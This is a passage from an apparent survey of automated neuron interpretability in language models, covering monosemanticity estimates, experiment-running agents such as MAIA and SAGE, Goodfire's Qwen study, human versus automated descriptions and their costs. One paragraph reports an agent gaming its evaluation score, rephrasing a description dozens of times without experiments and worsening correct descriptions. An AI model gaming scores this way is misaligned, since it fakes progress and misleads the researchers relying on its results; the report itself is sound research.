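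Cammarata already concedes part of this in the essay, writing that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing, on the layer, and most of all on how far down the range of activations one looks. One neuron in the essay responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and the steam engines of the period. He says that weak activations usually add related subjects like these without making the neuron incomprehensible. In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of the patterns in the strong activations were not arbitrary mixtures. He regards any single score as a rough guide and cares more about why patterns share a neuron.

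He also describes the opposite error. Because his tool looked only at the preceding words, it sometimes reported unrelated patterns for the Titanic neuron when the neuron was detecting that "boat" was about to come next. In a frontier model, another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. When he decoded the web addresses, they contained words with "pr".

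The "press" neuron from the 2021 study is a good test of both positions, because Geva and colleagues printed all 25 of its top prefixes. The share that belongs to one job depends on what we accept as related:

| What counts as part of the job | Prefixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in "press" | 21 | 84% |
| Also the related word "news" | 22 | 88% |
| Also a place where "press" is a likely next word | 23 | 92% |
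| Also "switched", since people press switches | 25 | 100% |

If a job has to account for 90% of the strongest examples, this neuron fails on the first two rows and passes on the third. Cammarata's reasoning supports the second and third rows. "News" relates to "the press" much as "do it yourself" relates to "diy", and the prefix that stops where "press" would fit resembles the texts where "boat" comes next.

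The last row illustrates Nanda's objection. "Press" and "switched" are easy to link, but nothing in the prefixes shows that the neuron responds to that link. With enough ingenuity, someone could connect almost any two words this way. A V shape is a stronger explanation because a single property covers all the examples and can be used to predict new ones. It is hard to predict the next link in a chain of associations, which can be made to fit whatever the neuron responds to. The 90% estimate includes poles with either kind of explanation.

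The threshold matters even more for this neuron than the choice of related words, because "press" probably accounts for only a tiny fraction of all its activations. The neuron may respond mainly to one pattern in its 25 strongest activations but to no recognisable pattern across its whole range.

Two checks would make the dispute easier to settle. To test a proposed link, a researcher could predict which other texts should activate the neuron and run the model on them. If "switched" belongs with "press" because of buttons and switches, sentences about pushing buttons should activate the neuron too. To test the 90% figure, the researcher could mix the top texts of two unrelated neurons and ask the same auditor whether the combined list shows one main job. If the auditor often answers yes, much of the 90% could come from the auditor's skill at finding connections.

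Nanda also worries, according to the Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron that looks harmless could do something else when it and a particular other neuron are active together. Even accurate descriptions of single neurons wouldn't reveal this.

The number of neurons that act together is also large and grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models by keeping only the strongest neurons at each token and allowing the prediction error to rise by 2.9%, the same limit Tigges and colleagues reported. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But because the largest has 36 times as many neurons, the number needed at each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The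 number also rose with size in the Qwen3, OLMo and Granite families, though by much less.

inneratom-ai also questions the figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts, while one shared expert processes every token. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and left the shared expert intact. Counting the shared expert's neurons as well raises the share to about 18%, or 12% if all the neurons compete for places in a single ranking.

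In two other models of this type, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each expert a narrow range of tokens, so the expert's neurons can respond only to those. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. These measurements are about how many neurons a model uses, not whether each neuron responds to only one pattern. A labelling study to test the 90% estimate directly is still to come.

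## Agents that test descriptions by experiment

A language model that can measure a neuron's activations can test a proposed pattern itself. For the "press" neuron, it could write sentences about pushing buttons and measure whether the neuron responds to them. Researchers call a language model an agent when it chooses a step, carries it out with software tools, and uses the result to choose the next one.

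### The experimental loop

Details differ between systems, but the loop is roughly this:

1. Read the texts that activate the neuron most, and propose one or more descriptions.
2. Write texts that should activate the neuron if a description is right, and similar texts that shouldn't.
3. Run the subject model on these texts and record the activations.
4. Keep, revise or drop each description, then return to step 2.
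5. Stop when new tests no longer change the result, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose the agent's first description of the "press" neuron is "mentions of the news media". It might run these four tests (the activations are invented):

| Text | Prediction | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| She spoke to the press | active | 9 |
| She spoke to the reporters | active | 0 |
| He did a bench press | inactive | 8 |
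| He did a bench dip | inactive | 0 |

The description fails on the second and third texts, but "the word 'press'" fits all four. In the next round, the agent could try "PRESS", "pressing" and "espresso" to see how exact the match has to be.

The first two texts differ in only one word, so that word must account for the difference in activation. Corpus text rarely allows such a clean comparison, because the topic, grammar and neighbouring words all change together. A fixed set of examples is also chosen before anyone knows which mistakes the explainer will make, so it may lack the near misses that would expose them. An agent can choose its tests after seeing the description, and can write a sentence that no corpus contains.

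The loop is limited because the agent tests only the inputs it generates. Testing sentences about reporters can show that "news media" is too broad a description, but it won't reveal that the neuron also responds to "switched" unless the agent tests that word too. Finding out what else activates a neuron still requires searching a corpus.

### MAIA's experiments on image models

OpenAI's revision step of 2023, in which GPT-4 wrote counterexamples to its own descriptions, was a short version of this loop. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, gave an agent much more freedom. Their system, MAIA, uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to study neurons in image models. It writes short Python programs that can:

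- find the 15 images in a large collection that activate a neuron most
- generate new images from a written prompt
- edit an image, for example by adding antelope horns to a horse
- measure the neuron's activation on any image and show which region caused it
- record results for later experiments

Rott Shaham and colleagues had MAIA describe 100 neurons in each of three image models. They compared its descriptions with those of MILAN, an older system that only labels the images that activate a neuron most, and with those of human experts who used MAIA's tools on a quarter of the neurons. To score the descriptions, the researchers had GPT-4 write prompts for seven images that each description implied would activate the neuron and seven that it implied wouldn't. Another copy of GPT-4 matched each description with the prompts that fitted it best and worst, and the researchers measured the neuron's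 response to images generated from those prompts.

MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than MILAN's in all three models, and often about as well as the experts'. But the test only compares the three descriptions with each other. If all of them missed what a neuron responds to, none of the images would show it.

A second test avoided this problem by using 85 artificial neurons whose correct descriptions the researchers knew. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. People saw the correct description and chose which of two others matched it better. They preferred MAIA's to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the experts' 53% of the time. They preferred the experts' to MILAN's 83% of the time, but the experts described only a quarter of the neurons, so this figure isn't directly comparable with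 MAIA's 73%.

MAIA did worse on average when it could use only the top images or only generated ones than when it could use both. It can get ideas from the top images and test them with generated images. A better image generator also improved the results. The generators sometimes ignored instructions, so the researchers told MAIA to ask for things to be replaced rather than removed, such as by requesting a plain shirt instead of a bow tie. Editing inputs is easier for agents that study language models, because they can swap one word for another exactly.

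Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA still needs human supervision because it can favour evidence for its existing hypothesis or draw conclusions from too few tests. As a partial remedy, they let it use a fresh copy of GPT-4V, with no record of the earlier experiments, to describe what a set of images had in common. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) uses a different safeguard. It instructs an agent that studies the parts of a language model to propose two to five hypotheses that could explain every new result.

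One test gives some idea of whether MAIA's experiments find anything useful. The researchers trained an image model to recognise four breeds of dog, each of which usually appeared against its own type of background. They changed the pairings in the test images, so a model that relied on backgrounds would make mistakes. MAIA examined 50 neurons and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A classifier that used only those 22 got 83.7% of the test images right, compared with 73.1% for the original model. A classifier that used 22 neurons picked from the same data by a standard statistical method got 75.7%. The statistical method reached 86.5% when it had balanced data, which MAIA did not have.

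MAIA is still in use. *AnyBottle* (2026) runs a compact version of it on image models. The agent uses one to three prompts or edits per experiment and is told to conclude after 25 rounds.

### SAGE and other agents for language models

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, applied the loop to features of sparse autoencoders and transcoders in three language models. GPT-5 plays every role. It reads the ten texts that activate a feature most and proposes four hypotheses, at least one of which has to say what should not activate the feature. It then writes a test text for each hypothesis and sees the activations. There are four possible outcomes:

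- Accept: the text activates the feature strongly, as predicted.
- Reject: repeated tests fail or contradict the hypothesis.
- Refine: the prediction is partly right, so GPT-5 changes the hypothesis and writes a new test.
- Refute: the result contradicts the prediction, but GPT-5 keeps the hypothesis for now and tries another text to find out why.

After every hypothesis has been tested this way, GPT-5 reviews the evidence, requests more tests if necessary, and combines the accepted hypotheses into a final description. The description lists them separately if they don't overlap.

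Neuronpedia's method had described one feature in Qwen3-4B as "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", neither of which activated the feature, and narrowed the description to the ending of "can't". SAGE also confirmed that a feature in Gemma-2-2B responded to locks in program code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once, and found that it did not respond to "He turned the lock on the door."

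Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-step method, using GPT-5 as the explainer for both. To measure generative accuracy, they had a language model write sentences from the description alone, then calculated the share of sentences whose peak activation exceeded half the maximum in the feature's ten top texts. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on texts from high, medium and low ranges of activation. The table shows their results averaged over the four layers they tested in each model.

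| Subject model | Generative, one-step | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, one-step | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy roughly doubled, while predictive accuracy rose much less, and in one layer of Qwen3-4B not at all. The difference makes sense because the two measures penalise different errors. A description that is too broad fails the generative test. For example, "negative contractions" would fail for a feature that doesn't respond to "don't" or "won't", because most sentences written from that description will contain one of them. But a description that is too narrow can pass easily. If a feature responded to ten words, a description that named only one of them would score close to 1.

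SAGE also has an advantage on this measure because its loop accepts a hypothesis when text written from that hypothesis activates the feature, which is nearly the same test. The predictive scores are therefore better evidence of whether the descriptions improved overall, and they suggest a modest gain. The sample has only ten features per layer and includes no feed-forward neurons.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report another improvement, but their numbers don't support it. For each hypothesis, their agent writes 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 matched controls that shouldn't. After up to four rounds of revision, it ranks the original and revised descriptions on seven measures. A revised description ranked first for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet as the explainer, 79% with Gemini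 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini.

Each original description was compared with up to four revised ones. If all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and for Claude, which was tested on only 60 features, are about what chance would produce. With GPT-4o mini, the original description ranked first more often than the revised description from any single round. Comparing the original with only the final revision would have been a fairer test.

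Some individual revisions were clearly better than the original descriptions. One Gemma-2 feature was originally described as responding to expressions of knowledge in texts about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent's tests showed that it responds to informal French. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also ran their system directly on feed-forward neurons, in a model trained to have mostly zero weights. The system found neurons that respond to various elements of Python code, including some that other researchers had already identified by hand. That model is an easy case, because its developers trained it this way to make its parts easier to interpret.

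Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent during a research programme in late 2025, and it scored no better than Paulo and colleagues' one-step method. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 for both methods and compared the descriptions on 27 features of Gemma-2-2B. Averaged over detection, fuzzing and similarity in meaning, the agent scored 81.6% and the one-step method 83.8%.

The agent could write texts that should activate a feature, texts that shouldn't, matched pairs that differ in one element, and texts designed to break its current hypothesis. It used these tests to correct some mistakes. The one-step method had attributed one feature to the preposition "on", but the agent found that it responds to nouns about television. The agent also found that another feature responds to recorded evidence, not to the word "video" in general.

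But the agent could also see its scores, and it often tried to raise them instead of running experiments. With one feature, it tested four hypotheses over five rounds, then rephrased its description 45 times without running another experiment, which raised the score by 2%. It rarely used the tool for changing a feature's activation and observing the effect on the model's output, because the results didn't raise the scores. In several runs, it found a correct description and then revised it into a worse one. A simple script beat both the agent and the one-step method by trying several ways of writing a description and keeping the one that scored highest.

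These results are compatible with SAGE's. Detection and fuzzing hardly penalise a description for being too broad, the error that experiments correct best. SAGE also used a much stronger language model. Hiding the score from the agent until it has finished would at least prevent the endless rephrasing.

### Optimising a text for one neuron

All these agents need a hypothesis before they can write a test. Another approach starts with an arbitrary text and automatically changes it to maximize a neuron's activation. *ContextBench* (2025), a set of tests for such methods, traces the idea to image models, where researchers start with noise and adjust every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.

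A program can't adjust a word slightly, because there is nothing between one token in the vocabulary and the next. One widely used method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, instead uses the gradient to estimate which replacements for each token would raise the neuron's activation. It tries a selection of the most promising replacements, keeps the best text and repeats. The method was originally a tool for attacking language models, but it can also find texts that activate a chosen neuron very strongly.

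The resulting texts are often unreadable. *ADAPT* (2026) describes them as "gibberish" that mixes languages, scripts, punctuation and fragments of words. The procedure doesn't favour sensible text, and only a tiny share of possible token sequences are sensible, so the strongest activations it finds will usually come from nonsense. Such a text may activate a neuron through a combination of fragments that never occurs in practice, and a person reading it can't tell which fragments matter or why.

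One remedy is to penalise text that a language model finds unlikely. The program then minimises

−activation + λ × average surprise

where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives each token, and λ sets how much fluency counts. Suppose a string of fragments has an activation of 12 and an average surprise of 9, and a normal sentence has an activation of 8 and a surprise of 3. With λ = 0, the totals are −12 and −8, so the program prefers the fragments. With λ = 1, they are −3 and −5, so it prefers the sentence.

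There is no correct value of λ, so Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, look for a range of texts, each of which activates the neuron more strongly than any more fluent text found. A reader can start with the fluent ones and see what changes as the activation rises. Thompson and colleagues think the method is most useful for exploring how a model reacts to text slightly outside its usual range, which a corpus search can't do. It might also help with neurons that no text in the corpus activates.

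Even a fluent optimised text doesn't show which of its properties activates the neuron. In one evaluation in *ADAPT*, raters judged how clearly each optimised text showed a feature's pattern, but they also saw a description of the pattern and the feature's top corpus texts. The researchers had written the descriptions because some patterns are hard to infer from the top texts. The raters therefore only had to recognise a pattern they had been given, which is much easier than discovering one. An agent could draw further hypotheses from optimised texts and then test those hypotheses with ordinary sentences.

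### Goodfire's study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

Tigges and colleagues applied agents to ordinary feed-forward neurons in a current model and combined the resulting descriptions with measurements of how much the neurons matter. Goodfire published the study on 10 November 2026 as the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. It considers three ways in which neurons could have turned out to be the wrong thing to study:

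- Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, so that only groups of neurons or directions would be meaningful.
- Each neuron might activate strongly on such varied inputs that no short description covers them.
- Descriptions might be too imprecise to predict when a neuron activates and how strongly.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how many activations the model needs. According to inneratom-ai, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total in each layer. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations at each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which is the average surprise defined above computed from its own predictions, rose by 2.9%.

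For example, if the loss were initially 2.00, it would rise to about 2.06, and the model's typical probability for the correct next token (the geometric mean) would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. That is a small change for removing so many activations, but particular abilities can be damaged much more than the average. Tigges and colleagues also discuss restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, in which a neuron's gate and linear readings are both negative, so removing activations seems to have harmed reasoning more than average performance. The "again" neuron in OLMo-7B made sense only when both readings were negative, so discarding such activations may remove meaningful information as well as noise.

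Next, the researchers traced which earlier neurons cause a neuron to activate and which later neurons use its output. They grouped similar traces into modes, each representing one computational role. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. The rest had only a few important modes.

A neuron with one dominant mode doesn't necessarily respond to one kind of text. Tigges and colleagues deliberately give a neuron's role more weight than the similarity of the texts that activate it. The "John" neuron from Llama could be counted as having one mode or several, because it promotes the same word in text about password cracking and in the Gospels, but different earlier neurons presumably activate it in each case. The result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job.

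Dominance also depends on effect, so a neuron with a dominant mode can still occasionally do something else. For example, the study describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", which may be why they share a neuron.

Agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways.

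A judge given only a neuron's description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would activate in a passage, when the other passages were random text. This result shows that the descriptions identify roughly the right kind of text, but like the balanced tests discussed earlier, the test rarely penalises a description that is too broad.

**Simulation.** The judge predicted the neuron's activation at each token, and the researchers measured whether the subject model could work with these predictions in place of the real activations. Removing a neuron raises the loss, and good predictions should bring it back down. The score compares the improvement with the largest that the procedure could achieve:

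share recovered = (loss without the neuron − loss with predicted activations) / (loss without the neuron − lowest achievable loss)

As an invented example, suppose the loss is 2.0100 without the neuron and the procedure could at best reduce it to 2.0020. If the predicted activations reduce it to 2.0042, they recover 0.0058/0.0080 of the possible reduction, or about 73%, the figure Tigges and colleagues report for strong activations. If the intact model's loss is 2.0000, the predictions reverse only 58% of the total increase in loss, so the 73% depends partly on how close the procedure can get to the original loss.

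This is a more demanding test than the correlation that Bills and colleagues used. Halving every prediction leaves a correlation unchanged, but here it would make the neuron add the wrong amount to the residual stream. Mistakes also count for more where the neuron has more effect on the model's prediction of the next word. However, the figure covers only the range in which the neuron is strongly active, so it doesn't show that the descriptions explain weak activations.

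Using the descriptions, a language model wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is a far stricter test than SAGE's generative test, which required only half of the maximum activation in ten top texts. The result is good evidence that the descriptions capture what drives the activation and don't merely summarise the examples. The method also reaches the same goal as optimisation methods, but starts from a pattern that people can read. However, a text that activates a neuron very strongly doesn't show the description's limits, because someone who knew only one of the words the neuron responds to, such as "can't", could still write a text full of that word.

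Tigges and colleagues conclude that the more strongly a neuron activates, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. If so, what the descriptions miss mostly matters little to the model. The tests on descriptions support this better than the earlier scores for GPT-2 XL did, because one of them measures the effect on the model's predictions. However, they don't check near misses. SAGE's example of "don't" and "can't" shows that a description can correctly predict no activation on random text and still be wrong about the most similar words.

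Goodfire has a commercial interest in the subject. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, and that some of the money raised would go towards its core product. According to Contrary Research, Goodfire has sold access to an interpretability tool called Ember since December 2024. Ember was built around features of sparse autoencoders, so the company doesn't obviously gain from neurons being the better choice, but it does gain if customers believe that people can understand and control the inside of a language model. Outside researchers can run the same tests because the model's weights are public.

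### The same cut in 23 models

The study of 23 models by inneratom-ai, an outside check of the first result, appeared on LessWrong on 28 November 2026 without peer review. It covers 17 ordinary models and six mixture-of-experts models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and limits the rise in loss to 2.9% for every model.

The share fell with size in all four families of ordinary models, which fits the claim that a large model uses only a small part of itself at a time. But the number of neurons rose in every family:

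| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The families cover different size ranges, so the increases are not directly comparable. Models of similar size also differ widely. Granite's 2-billion-parameter model needs more neurons per token than OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model.

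These counts matter to someone who wants to account for everything a model does at one token. If 5% of the neuron descriptions needed for the largest Gemma 3 model were wrong, there would be about 14,000 wrong descriptions at every token. Explaining one answer may take far fewer neurons, because many of those active at a token have little to do with that answer.

Part of the increase may come from setting the limit as a percentage of each model's loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller absolute amount. The limit is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3.0, but only 0.058 for one with a loss of 2.0. Larger models therefore have to stay closer to their original predictions, which takes more neurons. Repeating the measurement with the same absolute limit for every model would show how much of the trend remains.

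When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert in Goodfire's own model, the fraction of neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. A shared expert with 512 neurons would account for this, because (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%. In that case, more than half of the neurons that remained active were in the shared expert, which was not cut. The 2.9% rise in loss is still valid, but it measures the effect of keeping a small part of the chosen experts and all of the shared one.

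The router may also have made the description tests easier. If an expert mostly received program code, the description "program code" would distinguish text that activates any one of its neurons from random text, even though it described the expert's input in general rather than what that neuron responds to. inneratom-ai notes that the choice of expert in this model depends relatively little on the token, so the effect may be small. Testing the descriptions on other passages that the router sends to the same expert would show whether this happened.

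## Automated and manual inspection compared in quality and cost

Geva and colleagues' students found a pattern in the texts that activated each neuron they examined, while GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons scored only 0.151 on average. This doesn't show that people did better, because the two results measure different things. The students looked for what the activating texts had in common, whereas most automated scores measure how well a description predicts a neuron's response to new text. Nobody tested whether the students' descriptions could predict anything.

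### Reading for coherence

Even when people answer the same question, their results depend on how strict they are. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 ReLU neurons. They rated its neurons and the features of a sparse autoencoder by hand. For each unit, the rater looked at texts from the whole range of activation and at the words the unit makes more likely, formed an interpretation, and gave points:

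- 0 to 3 for confidence in the interpretation
- 0 to 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fit it
- 0 to 3 for how well the promoted words fit it
- 1 if some promoted words don't fit, but differ clearly in strength from those that do
- 0 to 3 for how specific the interpretation is

The maximum score is 14, because a unit with full marks for its promoted words can't earn the extra point. The median neuron scored 0. Cammarata explains that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about a neuron with that score.

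Geva and colleagues' students also studied ReLU neurons, and much of the difference between the two results probably comes from the rules for recording patterns. One neuron in the one-layer model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The students could have recorded these as four patterns, but the rubric requires a single interpretation. The models also differ. The one-layer model's neurons were active on average on nearly half of the tokens in random text, so a rater who looks at the whole range of activation will see very mixed text.

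Bricken and colleagues also compared manual and automated ratings on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. They rated the trained model's features higher by hand, but the shuffled copy's features had the higher median score in the automated test, in which Anthropic's language model Claude 2 described each feature and predicted its activations. Many of the shuffled copy's features respond to a single token, as in Heap and colleagues' later experiments. The copy's manual ratings were lower partly because the rubric also considers the words a feature promotes, and with shuffled weights those words are unrelated to the input.

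This advantage came from what the rubric measured, which a program can also measure. Bricken and colleagues had Claude judge whether promoted words fitted a description. Its median accuracy was 74% for the trained model's features, 53% for that model's neurons and 50% for the shuffled copy, the same as guessing. The neurons did almost as badly on this test as they had when scored by hand.

### Descriptions written by people

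Researchers have to score human and automated descriptions in the same way to compare their quality. In 2023, OpenAI had contractors write descriptions of neurons and evaluate them, and reported that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's. GPT-4 was also worse at judging descriptions, according to Atkinson and Feucht, who write that simulation had not reached human performance.

Choi and colleagues ran a more detailed comparison in 2024:

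1. Four experts each described several random neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The one whose descriptions consistently scored highest, who was also one of the researchers, did the rest of the work.
2. This annotator described one randomly chosen pole of each of 100 random neurons, using the same set of activating texts as the explainer and without seeing its descriptions.
3. The annotator could score a draft with the trained judge and revise it, and wrote an average of three descriptions per neuron. The explainer wrote 25.
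4. For each neuron, Choi and colleagues kept the best description from each side and scored it on texts that neither side had used.

The explainer's descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the annotator's 0.55. The explainer's scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons. With the larger, prompted judge, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34, and the explainer's descriptions scored higher on 65 neurons. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce either difference.

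The explainer still had 25 attempts while the annotator had three, and scores rise quickly over the first few attempts. Comparing the annotator's best description with the best of three automated ones would show how much of the gap comes from the number of attempts. The result also concerns only one annotator, so it doesn't show how much annotators differ.

One of the printed examples also suggests that the gap may not matter much to a reader. For a neuron that responds to reinforcement learning, a way of training models by reward, the explainer wrote "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning" and gave three examples. The annotator wrote nearly the same thing with a longer list of examples, but that description scored 0.74 and the explainer's scored 0.83. This difference is larger than the average gap between them, yet either description would give a reader the same idea of the neuron.

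Automated and manual inspection mostly agreed on which neurons are hard to describe, as their scores tended to rise and fall together. This makes it less likely that low scores come only from the explainer's weaknesses, though they could still come from a weak judge or from texts that mislead both people and the explainer.

Two comparisons found little difference in quality between human and language model descriptions of autoencoder features. In EleutherAI's comparison, a researcher described 35 features of GPT-2 and language models described 350. The descriptions were similar in quality, though 35 features are too few to detect a small gap. EleutherAI also notes that people don't always write with detection and fuzzing scores in mind, and that descriptions people find good may need a different measure. Paulo and colleagues later reported that descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet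 and a person scored about the same.

The 2026 comparison of ADAG's descriptions with human ones had a broadly similar result. These comparisons suggest that an explainer now does about as well as a person who reads the same texts for a few minutes. They don't show how either would compare with someone who spent a day on one neuron.

### Making human ratings cheaper

People can also rate descriptions that a program has written. Most such studies show raters only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, so they measure only recall. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead set out to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across a whole collection of images.

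Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, looked at 15 images per task and selected those that showed the concept in a neuron's description. Each task cost $0.06, or $0.004 per image rated. Having three people rate all 50,000 images in the collection would cost $600 for one description of one neuron.

A random sample would be cheaper, but it wastes most of the ratings. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 images show a lizard and the description is "lizards". A random sample of 90 images contains 0.9 lizards on average, and about 39% of such samples contain none. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then gives them less weight. If h(x) is what image x contributes to the correlation, p(x) its chance of selection in an ordinary random sample and q(x) its chance in the new one, then

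estimate = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

If the program draws each lizard image 20 times as often as each non-lizard image, about 15 of 90 draws will show a lizard. The program then gives each lizard draw one twentieth of the weight of a non-lizard draw to correct for the oversampling.

Ideally, q would favour images that show the concept and strongly activate the neuron. Nobody knows in advance which images show the concept, so the researchers used guesses from SigLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. With these guesses, they reached the same accuracy using about a thirtieth of the ratings.

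Workers also make mistakes. On clear concepts such as lizards, 13% of their answers were wrong. This matters most for rare concepts, where false positives can easily outnumber true ones. If a concept appears in 1% of images and one worker says that it is present, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the worker is right:

0.87 × 0.01 / (0.87 × 0.01 + 0.13 × 0.99) ≈ 0.06

If a second worker independently agrees, the probability rises to 0.31, and if a third does too, it rises to 0.75. A majority vote would treat the concept as present in all three cases. If SigLIP's initial estimate were 0.5, a single "yes" would raise the probability to 0.87. Starting from SigLIP's estimates cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

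Together, the two savings cut the estimated cost of the main study from $108,000 to $720. The study covered five methods, two image models and 100 neurons per model, with 90 images for each description and two workers for each image. Oikarinen and colleagues expected a typical error of about 12% in the estimated correlation, or 16% if they used SigLIP only to choose the images and not to interpret the workers' answers.

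Linear Explanations, a method that picks concepts from a fixed list to fit the whole range of activation, did best in both models. SigLIP had helped to write its descriptions, so the fairer results to compare are those that don't also use SigLIP to interpret the answers. In those results, Linear Explanations had average correlations of 0.18 and 0.15, while MAIA, the agent that runs its own experiments, reached only 0.12 and 0.09. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods based on language models focus too much on the strongest activations and sometimes produce a poor description.

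The same approach should work for language models, but reading 15 excerpts takes longer than glancing at 15 images, so each rating would cost more. A model that compares texts with descriptions could replace SigLIP. Even without such a model, Oikarinen and colleagues saved a lot by sampling images with probability proportional to the squared difference between the neuron's activation and its average. This square is also large for strongly negative activations, so the method would cover both poles of a gated neuron.

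In a study of image models by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, raters saw the images that activated a neuron most and least, then predicted whether another image would activate it strongly. This tests coherence more objectively than asking people whether they see a pattern. Raters don't have to describe the pattern, so the test also captures patterns that people can recognise but not put into words. A similar test could help settle how many language neurons have a pattern at all before researchers try to describe it.

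### The price of each step

Finding the activating text costs little per neuron, because one pass through the corpus finds it for every neuron. Choi and colleagues' collection included 10 billion tokens of web text. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so processing that much text with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations. An A100 graphics processor running at 40% of its top speed would need about 360 hours, costing about $640 at the rate Choi and colleagues paid. This rough estimate leaves out the collection's chat logs and the work of keeping each neuron's list of activating text.

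The next two steps cost far more. GPT-4o-mini processed about 51 billion tokens to write 25 descriptions for each pole of all 458,752 neurons, which cost $15,951. Scoring the descriptions took 2,891 hours of processor time and cost $5,174. The total, excluding the search for activating text, is $0.046 per neuron, or about a tenth of a cent per description. At the same price, describing GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons would cost about $14,000.

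Because of the cost, Choi and colleagues tested only 100 of the winning descriptions on texts that weren't used to choose them. They estimated that testing all of them would have taken another 116 hours of processor time. That is about $210, or 1% of what they had already spent.

EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that describing and scoring 1.5 million autoencoder features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. But its per-step prices assume only five excerpts per scoring test, which is too few to judge a single description.

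Paulo and colleagues put the cost of describing a million features at $200, which seems low. They show the explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature, and those excerpts alone would cost about $440 for a million features at the price per token implied by their scoring estimates. By either figure, writing a description is cheap, and scoring it on 100 excerpts costs many times more.

The table converts the published estimates to a price per neuron or feature. The last row assumes a person earns $20 an hour and works as fast as Choi and colleagues' annotator, who took 3.6 minutes per pole.

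| Work | Source | Price per neuron or feature |
|---|---|---|
| One description by Llama 3.1 70B | Paulo and colleagues | $0.0002 |
| One description by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EleutherAI | $0.0034 |
| Detection on 100 excerpts | Paulo and colleagues | $0.006 |
| Fuzzing on 100 excerpts | Paulo and colleagues | $0.007 |
| Simulation on 100 excerpts | Paulo and colleagues | $0.04 to $0.19 |
| 50 descriptions, scored by simulation | Choi and colleagues | $0.046 |
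| Experiments and description by MAIA | Oikarinen and colleagues | $0.65 to $1.16 |
| Crowd rating of one description | Oikarinen and colleagues | $0.72 |
| Human descriptions of both poles | calculated | $2.40 |

The cost of scoring rises in proportion to the number of excerpts, so checking more carefully for false matches costs more. With 100 inactive excerpts, a false-match rate of 3% can go unnoticed, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 inactive excerpts. Detection would then cost around $0.18 per feature, nearly four times what Choi and colleagues spent per neuron.

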